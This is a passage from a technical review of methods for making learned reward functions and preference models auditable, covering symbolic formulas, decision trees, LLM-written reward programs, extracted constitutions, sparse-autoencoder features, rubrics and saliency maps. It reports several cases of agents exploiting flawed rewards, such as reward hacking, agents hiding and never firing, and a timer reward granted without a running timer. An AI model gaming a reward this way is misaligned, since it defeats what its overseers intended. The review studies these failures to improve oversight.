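Researchers have used symbolic regression on constraints and rewards for some years, and two of the older examples are worth reading closely because the papers print their results. In *Deep Neural Network for Constraint Acquisition through Tailored Loss Function*, Vyhmeister, Paez and Gonzalez (2024) scattered points inside simple shapes and trained an equation learner to recover the boundaries. An equation learner is a small neural network whose units compute ordinary mathematical functions, so its weights form an equation. Their loss pushes a line towards one side of the data, emphasizes the points near the edge, and stops the line from drifting away.

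For a square with one corner cut off, one result was −4.678 ≤ X₁, where the true boundary was −5. That is close and easy to read. Another result for the same square was

$$18188.7953\le -4002.3703\,X_0+X_1 .$$

Although the reported error is only 1.06%, the inequality forbids the point (10, 10), which is well inside the square, because the right-hand side there is about −40,000. With the sign reversed, the inequality becomes roughly X₀ ≥ −4.5, which is close to a true boundary. Vyhmeister and colleagues noticed such reversals in their tests on a circle and suggest they occurred because nothing prevented the network from learning negative weights, which reverse an inequality.

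Their error measure also doesn't penalize constraints that are too loose. It is the share of data points that violate the learned inequality, so a useless constraint such as −1000 ≤ X₁ would score zero. They say the error should approach zero without necessarily reaching it. The equation learner could use only constants and linear terms in these experiments, even for the circle, so it could not find the short true answer, X₀² + X₁² ≤ 200. One inequality listed for the circle would cut off more than a quarter of it, yet its reported error is 1.23%. The inequality fits the smaller square dataset well, so the list probably has the two labels swapped.

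The other example, which concerns rewards, is LISR, from *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues, 2020). LISR evolves reward formulas that help agents learn a task. It trains a separate agent with each formula, ranks the agents by their total score in the task, then mutates the best agents' formulas and swaps branches between them. Since the score already defines success, LISR only looks for a more frequent signal to learn from and doesn't infer anyone's wishes.

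Sheikh and colleagues print one formula, for the helicopter game PixelCopter. It has 22 operations, while the neural networks they compare it with have 5,634 parameters. They write that they "cannot claim" the formula is interpretable, but that it appears to rely on trigonometric functions of positions. Working through the printed code leads to a different conclusion.

Near the end, the code checks whether two quantities are equal. One is minus an absolute value, so it is never above zero. The other is either a square or a number that is at least 0.1, so it is never below zero. They can be equal only if both are zero, and that happens only if the number that stands for the agent's action, a, is zero too. Following this through to the last line, the whole function reduces to

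$$\text{reward}=\min(a/10,\ 0).$$

The helicopter's position, its speed, the obstacles and the trigonometry do not affect the reward. If the game numbers its actions 0 and 1, the reward is always zero. This is hard to reconcile with the report that agents trained only on symbolic rewards mastered the game, unless an action has a negative number or the ranking by game score accounted for most of their success. Twenty-two operations were few enough to print and follow one by one, but they still gave a misleading impression of what the reward depended on. Anyone who audits a formula should simplify it first, including simplifications like this one that depend on which values are possible.

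Newer work tends to combine formulas with language models or with other structures. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, learn a reward program for a robot arm from five demonstrations. A language model writes the structure of the program, and a numerical search sets its thresholds and weights. The program, φ, measures progress, and the robot receives

$$R'=R+\gamma\,\varphi(s')-\varphi(s),$$

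where R is a simple signal for success, s is the state before a step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that makes progress and then undoes it gains nothing. A classic result says that a bonus of this form does not change which policies are best. A mistake in φ can therefore slow down learning, but it can't redefine the task. Xu and colleagues say that this eliminates reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what people wanted. That seems too strong, because an agent can still exploit a faulty R. An auditor with little time should read R first.

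*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) deals with rewards that depend on earlier events. Formulas over the agent's measurements determine when a reward machine moves from one stage to another. One version infers these formulas for a hidden reward function, and they are supposed to give the user useful information about that function.

In both cases, the evidence shows how well agents learn, not whether people understand the formulas. Nobody seems to have fitted a formula to a trained reward model or cost network and then tested whether people could find its mistakes.

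### Reward functions as decision trees

A decision tree splits a calculation into a few choices, each of which leads left or right, until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, learn such trees from pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry model, applied here to whole runs of an agent. Ordinary trees make abrupt choices, which the usual training methods for neural networks can't adjust gradually. In a differentiable tree, each node instead gives a probability of going left, and the reward for a state x is a weighted average over the leaves:

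$$r(x)=\sum_{\ell}P_\ell(x)\,r_\ell .$$

Here $P_\ell(x)$ is the probability that x reaches leaf $\ell$, and $r_\ell$ is the reward at that leaf. After training, an engineer can use this soft average or make the tree hard, so that each state gets the reward of its most probable leaf.

Their clearest example is CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. A run is good for as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. A program used this rule to pick the better run from each pair of random runs. In those runs, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart reached the end of the track, so the comparisons gave little information about the limit on the cart's position.

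The learned tree had three nodes and four leaves. Kalra and Brown drew each node as a map with the cart's position along one axis and the pole's angle along the other. The maps showed clear boundaries for the angle but none that kept the cart on the track. Agents trained on the hard version of this reward still scored a perfect 200. When they started at the edge of the track, they averaged 7.7, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural network reward learned from the same comparisons failed in the same way, averaging 20.7 from the edge, but the researchers could identify that network's fault only after training agents on it.

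Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment because it doesn't show in ordinary performance. The tree made it visible in advance, but only to a reader who knew that the cart's position should matter and could therefore notice that a boundary was missing.

Trees are harder to read when the inputs are images. For the video games Breakout and Beam Rider, the researchers sorted game frames by how likely each node was to send them left, and looked at the frames at the two extremes. The Breakout tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks, but they found no sign that it recognised the ball hitting a brick, which is what scores points. The Beam Rider tree gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and zero once it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when a ship explodes and when the player loses a life, and the tree had apparently learned to treat the flash as bad. Agents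 trained on this reward hid at one side of the screen and never fired, as did agents trained on a standard neural reward network.

These diagnoses are impressive, but the people who made them had built the trees and knew the true rewards, so it is unknown whether an outsider would have read the same frames the same way. Size is also a problem. A depth-four tree for a grid of handwritten digits had 15 nodes, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to say exactly how it sorted the digits.

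A reader can trace a hard reward through a few choices, whereas a soft reward blends all the leaves. But agents did better with soft rewards. In the digit task, they reached 97.3% of the best possible result with soft rewards and 92.9% with hard ones, and soft rewards also gave the best results in the video games. An engineer will therefore be tempted to show the auditor the hard tree and train the agent on the soft one, which raises the fidelity question again.

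### Reward functions as code

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward function as a Python program. It gets no description of the task beyond the instruction that each agent receives, so it has to work out from demonstrations what counts as success. The method has three phases:

1. The language model looks at expert runs and at runs by a random agent, and writes a first set of reward programs.
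2. An evolutionary search improves them. A program is fit if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. To produce a mutation, the language model receives a program's code together with states that it scored badly and the rewards it gave them, and rewrites the code.
3. An agent trains on the best program. Its runs join the bad examples, since they may contain tricks that the program wrongly rewards, and the search resumes.

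Sapora and colleagues needed the third phase only for simulated robots. In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball", eight expert runs per task were enough to produce a program that ranked every expert state above every non-expert state, even on test data. The table compares the success rates of agents trained on the true reward, on GRACE's programs, and with GAIL, an established imitation method that received 2,000 expert runs per task.

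| BabyAI task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open the door that matches the key (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Put an object between two others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Swap two balls between rooms (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The researchers invented the three new tasks because the language model might have seen code for the public ones. Agents hardly learned two of them even with the true reward, so those two are of little use for judging GRACE. On the third, agents trained with GRACE's reward did less than half as well as agents trained with the true reward, a much weaker result than on the public tasks. This is only one task, but it is the best evidence here on whether GRACE can infer an unfamiliar goal.

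In AndroidWorld, a simulated phone, the method learned rewards for three Clock app tasks from 8 to 12 demonstrations each. Its programs again separated the expert states perfectly from the bad examples. The bad examples came from other apps, such as the calculator and the calendar, so the test was easier than it sounds.

Reading the code can reveal mistakes that such scores don't. In the two-door task, GRACE often produced rewards that ignored the order in which the agent opened the doors. In the two-ball task, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that one relevant bad example is enough to fix either error, but someone has to notice the error first.

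The printed program for setting a timer is a good exercise for an auditor. It gives the full reward of 100 as soon as the right digits are on the screen, and according to a comment in the code, the timer need not be running. The name of the test task, "ClockTimerEntry", suggests that this was enough for the benchmark, but a person who asks a phone to set a timer and walks away would expect the timer to be running.

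Other faults are less obvious. To work out the requested time, the program looks for whole numbers in front of words such as "hour" and "minute". If it finds none, it defaults to one minute, so an agent asked for "half an hour" would earn full marks for setting a one-minute timer. An agent asked for "1.5 hours" would earn full marks for a five-hour timer, because the program picks up only the 5. The relevant lines are readable, but they are a small part of a program of more than 200 lines, and a reader is unlikely to find these errors without trying out some requests.

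Comments can make a program harder to audit. The program for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, refers to its inputs only by number. One comment describes a "strong bonus" for negative values of features 0 and 1, because expert states usually have them. The code instead subtracts 2.5 points for a value of −1 in either feature, and 2 points for a value of +1. The language model seems to have made a sign error, and an auditor who trusts the comment will approve a rule that the code doesn't implement. Hopper agents trained on GRACE's rewards scored about 2,143, against 2,212 with the true reward, so their performance would not have raised suspicion either.

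A program also needs inputs that can be referred to by name. Sapora and colleagues give the example of "navigate to the cat", which is hard to program because it is hard to describe a cat in terms of pixels. They suggest letting the program call a trained image recogniser for such concepts. An auditor could then check the rest of the program's logic, but would have to trust the recogniser to identify cats correctly.

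## Putting a language model's learned preferences into words

Judgments about text depend almost entirely on concepts that, like the cat in GRACE's example, are easy to recognise but hard to program. A few lines of Python can't detect whether an answer is polite, complete or condescending, but a language model can do so fairly well. Researchers therefore write preferences as sentences and have a language model apply them.

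An auditor who asks what a reward model prefers may receive any of three documents, which look similar because each is a list of statements about good and bad answers.

- A description of the preference data lists patterns in people's recorded choices. A reward model trained on those choices may have learned something else.
- A description of the reward model names features inside the network. It concerns the system that will run, provided that the names fit the features.
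- A rubric is a list of criteria that replaces the reward model. A language model scores answers against it, so the auditor reads the text in use, but the language model decides how to interpret it.

### Principles from recorded choices

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles called a constitution, and a language model gives feedback according to it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this backwards. They start from people's choices between two answers and look for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them. The method, ICAI for short, has five steps:

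1. Propose. A language model sees one comparison at a time, with the winner marked, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Cluster. Many suggestions are nearly the same. The method turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and groups the neighbours.
3. Deduplicate. It picks one principle at random from each group.
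4. Test. A language model applies each principle to the comparisons and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant". The method counts how often the votes match people's choices.
5. Filter. It drops principles that don't help, along with those relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the best few.

To test a constitution, the researchers give the whole text to a language model and ask it to judge new comparisons. On ordinary data, this test reveals little about the constitution, because a language model without one already agrees well with people. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a collection of comparisons judged by people. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time. With a constitution extracted from 65 comparisons, it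 agreed 66% of the time, so the text changed its decisions. GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same constitutions and did no better than guessing.

The proposals come from single comparisons, and some never get beyond them. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found a principle that favours answers which engage with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. The random pick in step 3 can let such a principle stand for a whole group. They asked for more general principles, picked the one nearest the centre of each group, and in a second version derived principles from several similar comparisons at once. On data built from known principles or from clear differences in quality, this helped. On 500 ordinary comparisons about harmlessness, accuracy rose from 60.65% to 60.75%, which is half a comparison. (They ran each pair in both orders, so halves are possible.)

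A control constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same harmlessness test, compared with 60.75% for the extracted constitution. A judge whose instructions had nothing to do with harm therefore achieved more than half of the extracted constitution's advantage over guessing. The judge presumably relied on its own preferences, and an auditor who saw only the 60.75% would attribute those preferences to the constitution.

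### What separates two answers

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder to look for patterns in the numbers, then put those patterns into words. Like the autoencoder in the blocked-shortcut experiment, it compresses and reconstructs its input, but it can use only a few internal units for each input. With this restriction, each unit often comes to represent one recognisable thing, called a feature.

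The autoencoder's input is the embedding of one answer minus the embedding of the other. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, and the sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it. For each feature, a language model then reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis".

A second language model tests each description by judging, for 300 new pairs, which answer fits it better. Fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's actual values. It averaged 0.33, and on average 19.6 of the 32 features per dataset passed a test of statistical significance. That threshold is low, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise also looking at the underlying examples, which seems right given these results.

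The last step estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\ell).$$

$z$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are estimated from the data. People often favour longer answers, so without the length term, a feature that merely accompanies length would appear to influence their choices. The researchers convert $\beta$ into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

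The researchers applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Feature of an answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
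| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

LMArena is a public website where visitors vote for the better of two answers, and developers use the votes to rank and train models. Where the refusal feature was strong, one answer typically declined a toxic request and the other complied, often with unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, the preferred answer tended to be the refusal. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory preferences without seeing either one stated.

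Movva and colleagues looked at the examples behind the sustainability result and concluded that sustainability had nothing to do with most of the questions. A dislike of environmental advice is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic everywhere, including where someone asks about it. The description is accurate about the data, but an auditor needs the examples to know what was wrong with the answers that mentioned sustainability.

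The features also show which preferences a dataset can't measure. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, people's choices contain no information about whether they prefer secular answers. Developers can check how the answers differ before they pay anyone to choose between them. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that had been told to offer diverse values, and they differed more in content.

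Movva and colleagues then took the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and the loser, and trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. This is a gain of 37 percentage points (the paper's abstract says "37%"). The other scores stayed within the margin of error. That is a large effect for 1,000 labels, although the new model still failed more than half of the safety cases. The researchers used their method to find the comparisons, but they decided for themselves that the voters were wrong.

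ICAI produced no principles about refusals from the same LMArena data. Across five datasets, 28 of its 50 top principles were statistically significant predictors of people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 for the sparse autoencoder's features. If a constitution omits a pattern, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the data lack it.

Human checks of the descriptions were limited. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 descriptions and found all of them clear and 41 helpful, but they did not judge whether the descriptions matched the features. Some annotators in Community Alignment had written down reasons for their choices. According to a language-model judge, 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

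Such a list may describe much more of one reward model than of another. The LMArena features predicted choices almost as well as a trained reward model, scoring 0.700 against 0.716 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The HH-RLHF features scored 0.587 against 0.789, so the list left out most of what that reward model had learned. One likely reason is that the features come from the answers alone, and whether a refusal is appropriate depends on the question.

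### Readable features inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the features into the reward model itself. They call the design SARM and build it as follows:

1. They run a Llama language model on general web text and record the activity at its middle layer at the end of each sentence. A sparse autoencoder learns features from these recordings.
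2. They discard the upper half of the language model and connect the features directly to the score.
3. They train the result on about 80,000 pairs of answers, each with a recorded winner. The autoencoder stays fixed, while the lower half of the language model and the weights in the score adapt.

The score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is then a plain sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the answer and $w_i$ is its weight. A feature with a positive weight raises the score, and an inactive one contributes nothing. The formula is exact, since it is how the model computes its score. The labels are another matter, because another language model, GPT-4o, writes them after reading passages that activate each feature. Zhang and colleagues print a few with their passages.

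| GPT-4o's label | Weight | One of the passages behind it |
|---|---|---|
| calculations and programming | +0.00080 | the boxed answer to a mathematics problem |
| ethical considerations | +0.00071 | an invitation to ask further questions |
| derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | advice to live frugally and use aliases |
| harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | an instruction to delete evidence of hacking |

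The first and last labels fit. But an invitation to ask further questions, labeled "ethical considerations", is a standard chatbot closing line and has nothing to do with ethics. The other two passages for that feature are a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email and an offer to discuss equality and respect instead. The feature may respond to ethics or to the tone of a polite refusal. If it responds to the tone, the reward model rewards boilerplate, and an auditor who reads "ethical considerations" next to a positive weight will approve it. The label for the advice about aliases doesn't fit either, because the advice may help a criminal but isn't derogatory.

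Step 3 raises another doubt because the autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, and training then changed the layers that feed into it. GPT-4o labels the features after this training, so the labels refer to the final model, but nothing in the training ensures that each feature keeps a single meaning.

The autoencoder also has a lot of features to read, sixteen for every number in the layer it takes as input. In the version built from the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, that comes to 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active for each answer. A person can follow any single term of the sum, but can hardly follow 192 of them together when their labels are only approximate.

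SARM shows that a reward model can have a readable structure without losing accuracy. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice its size. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature, scores for good answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. This is better evidence of what the feature does than any label. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model that needs fewer resources from 256 such features, but then passes them through a small network, so no single weight shows what a feature contributes.

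Researchers can also name the scales a preference model will use before they fit the model. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ask a language model for reasons to choose each of two options and have it condense the reasons into ten or fifteen named scales. One scale for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private". They then find the direction in the embeddings that best matches each scale and let the preference model use only those directions to make predictions.

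In studies with 450 people choosing between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, these models predicted further choices better than models restricted to random directions. Predictions improved further when participants corrected what the model had inferred about them. Language-model answers seem harder to capture, since fifteen scales accounted for about 6% of the variation among them, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Much of the remaining variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences, but the names don't show how much of it matters.

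### Rubrics that do the scoring

A rubric avoids the labelling problem because the words come first and the score is based on them. Two reward models from 2026 differ in whether anyone can read the rubric before the system runs, which matters a good deal for auditing.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, build a fixed bank of criteria. A language model looks at pairs of answers from a public dataset and proposes criteria that tell the winner from the loser. Training gives each criterion a weight and concentrates on pairs that the current bank gets wrong or barely right. For those pairs, a language model writes new answers that are plausible but worse, and the method looks for criteria that expose the difference. It also removes criteria that contribute little. The finished system compares answers $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$ by computing

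$$F(x,a,b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,a,b).$$

A small network sets $\alpha_i(x)$, the relevance of criterion $i$ to the prompt, and the system uses only the six criteria that count most. The weight $w_i$ is the same for all prompts. A language-model judge supplies $z_i$, which is positive if answer $a$ meets the criterion better and negative if answer $b$ does. The system prefers $a$ if $F$ is above zero.

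On RubricBench, a test with human-written criteria and deceptively similar answers, the same judge model was right 59.0% of the time with criteria it wrote itself, 82.8% with the learned bank and 83.1% with the human criteria. The gap between the last two was wider on safety questions, where the learned bank scored 83.8% and the human criteria 92.5%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to people still being better at capturing rare, high-stakes distinctions, such as when to refuse, and an auditor would care about those distinctions most.

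The bank is frozen after training, so a person could read all of it in advance. However, the method includes no step in which a person judges whether a criterion is good. A criterion stays in the bank if it helps separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and a penalty for mentioning sustainability would have done that in Community Alignment.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates a new rubric for every comparison. One model reads the prompt and both answers and writes a few criteria, and a second model uses them to judge the answers. The larger version averaged 88.3% over three benchmarks. The rubrics raised the accuracy of a smaller, untrained judge from 76.4% to 85.8%.

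The system also writes each rubric after seeing the answers. In one printed example, the request is for an executive summary of a company. One of the two answers breaks off mid-sentence, and the rubric's first rule is that the summary must not do so. That is a good reason to reject the answer, but it reads more like an explanation of a verdict than a standard set beforehand. An auditor can inspect past rubrics but can't read the next one until the system has produced it.

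A large language model wrote the training rubrics, and the researchers kept those that led a judge to pick the recorded winner. This filter doesn't remove rubrics that reach the right verdict for a bad reason. The paper's main text mentions no human check of the rubrics.

When the researchers randomly deleted rubrics from an existing training set and retrained a reward model, accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. They conclude that many rubrics are redundant, but the small change could equally mean that the reward model made most of its decisions without relying on the rubrics.

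### When the list does not settle the decision

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs that a constitution tends to hide. A discoverer proposes the principles. An annotator applies each principle to a pair of answers and votes for A, B or "not applicable". An executor combines the votes, or the principles themselves, into one decision. In ICAI the executor is a language model that reads the whole list, and nobody sees how it weighs one principle against another.

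A small example shows why the executor matters. Someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B has clear steps and tidy formatting but is wrong about the interaction. The constitution has three principles, each with an accuracy invented for this example, which is how often the principle matched people's choices in earlier comparisons.

| Principle | Vote | Past accuracy |
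|---|---|---|
| Prefer the answer with correct information | A | 70% |
| Prefer the answer with more detailed steps | B | 62% |
| Prefer the answer with clearer formatting | B | 60% |

Majority vote picks B, two to one, but an executor that follows the most accurate applicable principle picks A. Both use the same three principles and the same annotator votes, so the list alone does not determine the decision.

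A more careful executor might weight each principle's vote by the principle's past accuracy $p$. If the principles make their mistakes independently, the correct weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That gives 0.85 for A and 0.49 + 0.41 = 0.90 for B, so B wins narrowly. If the first principle had been right 75% of the time, its weight would be 1.10 and A would win. If detailed steps and clear formatting usually occur together, the two votes for B are closer to one vote, which also favours A. The constitution doesn't include the accuracies or correlations needed to work this out.

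Clifford and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), using six language models on each. They tested each executor with the original ICAI principles and with the output of ICAI+, their improved version. Accuracy is the share of new human choices the executor reproduces, and agreement is the share of comparisons in which it picks the same answer as the language-model judge.

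| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with judge, ICAI | Agreement with judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate applicable principle | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Many trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

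With the original principles held fixed, the judge and majority vote agreed only 73.4% of the time, while random choices would agree 50% of the time. The judge reproduced more human choices, but this doesn't show that it interprets the constitution better, because it can ignore a silly principle, fill a gap or fall back on its own preferences, as the judge with the cats-and-dogs constitution presumably did. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from the judge itself rather than the constitution.

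Single decision trees are easy to follow, but they did worst, partly because they need many leaves to count votes. For odd $d$, a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote over $d$ principles needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree that goes down a ranked list and stops at the first principle that applies needs only $2d+1$ leaves, or 59. A small tree therefore ends up closer to a ranking than to a count, even where counting fits people's choices better.

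The annotator adds its own uncertainty. When two models both labelled a principle applicable, they voted for the same answer about 73% of the time. (The introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles; the detailed tables give 72.2% for those and 73.0% for ICAI+.) But a single model's votes matched across repeated runs only 80.5% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency within each model, and perhaps eight percentage points come from differing interpretations of the principle.

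Different discoverers can also produce different principles from the same data. From PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting elaboration, managing cash flow and more detailed cleaning steps. A language-model judge using the two constitutions reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were close, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a good score doesn't identify a single explanation.

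Scores for individual principles can also mislead when the principles apply to very few comparisons. In one AlpacaEval run, half of the selected principles applied to at most about two of the 520 training comparisons (0.4%), which is too few to test them properly. Median accuracy on the training comparisons was 100%, but average accuracy fell from 88% on those comparisons to 59% on new ones.

ICAI+ changes the discoverer so that it tries each proposed principle on a small sample and soon drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it using examples where the principle succeeds and fails. The original method produced narrow principles, such as preferring more specific hashtags, while ICAI+ produced broader ones, often with an exception, such as preferring complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy".

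The gains are clearest for simple executors. Majority vote improved by almost four points and came within one point of the judge, so an auditor can now combine principles with a one-sentence rule and little loss of accuracy. But the judge and majority vote still disagree on more than one comparison in five, and agreement between annotator models on votes hardly changed. The exceptions may be part of the reason, because annotators must decide for themselves when detail becomes excessive. Models also agreed slightly less often on whether a refined principle applied, 80.9% of the time compared with 82.8% before.

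Approval should therefore cover the principles, the annotator model and the executor together. If the operator later replaces the annotator with a newer model, some decisions change even though the constitution's wording does not. Clifford and colleagues suggest using this instability by deliberately swapping the executor or the annotator before training, collecting the comparisons whose outcome changes, and having people read those first.

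## Inspecting a reward network that cannot be read

For some reward networks, such as the one trained on HH-RLHF, nobody has a short description that captures most of what they learned. The auditor can still give such a network any input and see the score, but it is hard to choose which inputs to try.

### Where the network is sensitive

Two kinds of map help with that choice. Gradient saliency takes one input, such as a frame from a game, and computes

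$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_i}$$

for each pixel $i$. This is how fast the reward $R$ would change if the pixel's value $x_i$ changed slightly. Plotting the size of these numbers gives a saliency map, in which bright pixels are the ones that matter most.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes in the input. Suppose the reward is min(1, 3x), where x runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the goal the agent covers. At x = 0.8 the reward has levelled off at 1, so the gradient is zero and the saliency map is dark, even though uncovering the goal completely would reduce the reward to 0.

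Occlusion tests a larger change than a gradient does. It blurs one patch of the image, records how much the reward changes, and moves on to the next patch. This suits video games, where objects cover many pixels and no single pixel matters much. Gradients suit small grids in which each pixel represents a separate object.

Both maps show where a network is sensitive, but not what it computes there. A bright goal square is consistent with "reward the agent for covering the goal" and with "reward the agent when no goal is in sight". To tell these apart, the auditor has to make an input for which the two rules give different rewards. That takes time and needs a definite hypothesis, so Michaud and colleagues use maps to suggest hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them. As far as they knew in 2020, nobody had applied such methods to reward functions.

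### A reward for not seeing the goal

The simplest case is an 11-by-11 grid with a goal in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A network learned to predict the reward from the grid before and after each move of an expert agent. It trained on the true rewards, so its task was easier than learning from people's inconsistent choices.

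The true rule needs both images because the agent hides the goal when it stands on it, so only the first image shows where the goal was. But the saliency maps showed that the network made little use of the first image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to give a reward of 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 otherwise. This rule gives the correct reward throughout the training data, where a goal disappears only when the agent covers it. They tested the guess on three inputs absent from the training data.

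| Test input | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| no goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| two goals, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | close to 0 |
| many goals, one of which the agent has just reached | 1 | negative |

The first two outputs match the guess, but the third doesn't quite, because the guessed rule never gives less than 0. The network seems to subtract something for the visible goals, which is equivalent when there is only ever one goal.

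The researchers then trained agents on a new map with two goals. The network gave about 0 on a goal and slightly less than 0 elsewhere, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Agents trained on these wrong rewards did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true ones. This makes sense, since goals still scored higher than all other positions.

The learned reward wouldn't work everywhere. Michaud and colleagues imagine a map with an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and achieve nothing. The inspection found a real error, but whether it matters depends on where people use the system, and the network contains no information about that.

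### The score display in Seaquest

Michaud and colleagues trained networks for the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest to predict from recent frames whether the player had just scored. The occlusion maps highlighted the ball in Breakout, which is sensible, but the score display in Seaquest.

The difference comes from timing. Seaquest updates its display in the same frame as the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels changed, not recognise the digits. Breakout updates its display one step too late to help. When the researchers removed the display from both games, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became very noisy.

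An auditor would probably have approved the Breakout network and rejected the Seaquest one. The table gives the scores of agents trained on each reward. All the learned rewards came from networks trained with the display on.

| Game | Display | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | on | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
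| Seaquest | on | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In both games, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. They came closest in Seaquest without the display, where the inspection had predicted the most trouble. The gap between 41% and 58% may be chance, but the maps didn't predict which reward would train the better agent.

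Michaud and colleagues fault the methods for treating all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes every nonzero output but not which behaviour is best. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may hardly change the numbers, but it can change where the agent goes. They also warn that methods like theirs can give a false sense of security, because the methods aren't guaranteed to reveal a problem.

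### Why different rewards can lead to the same behaviour

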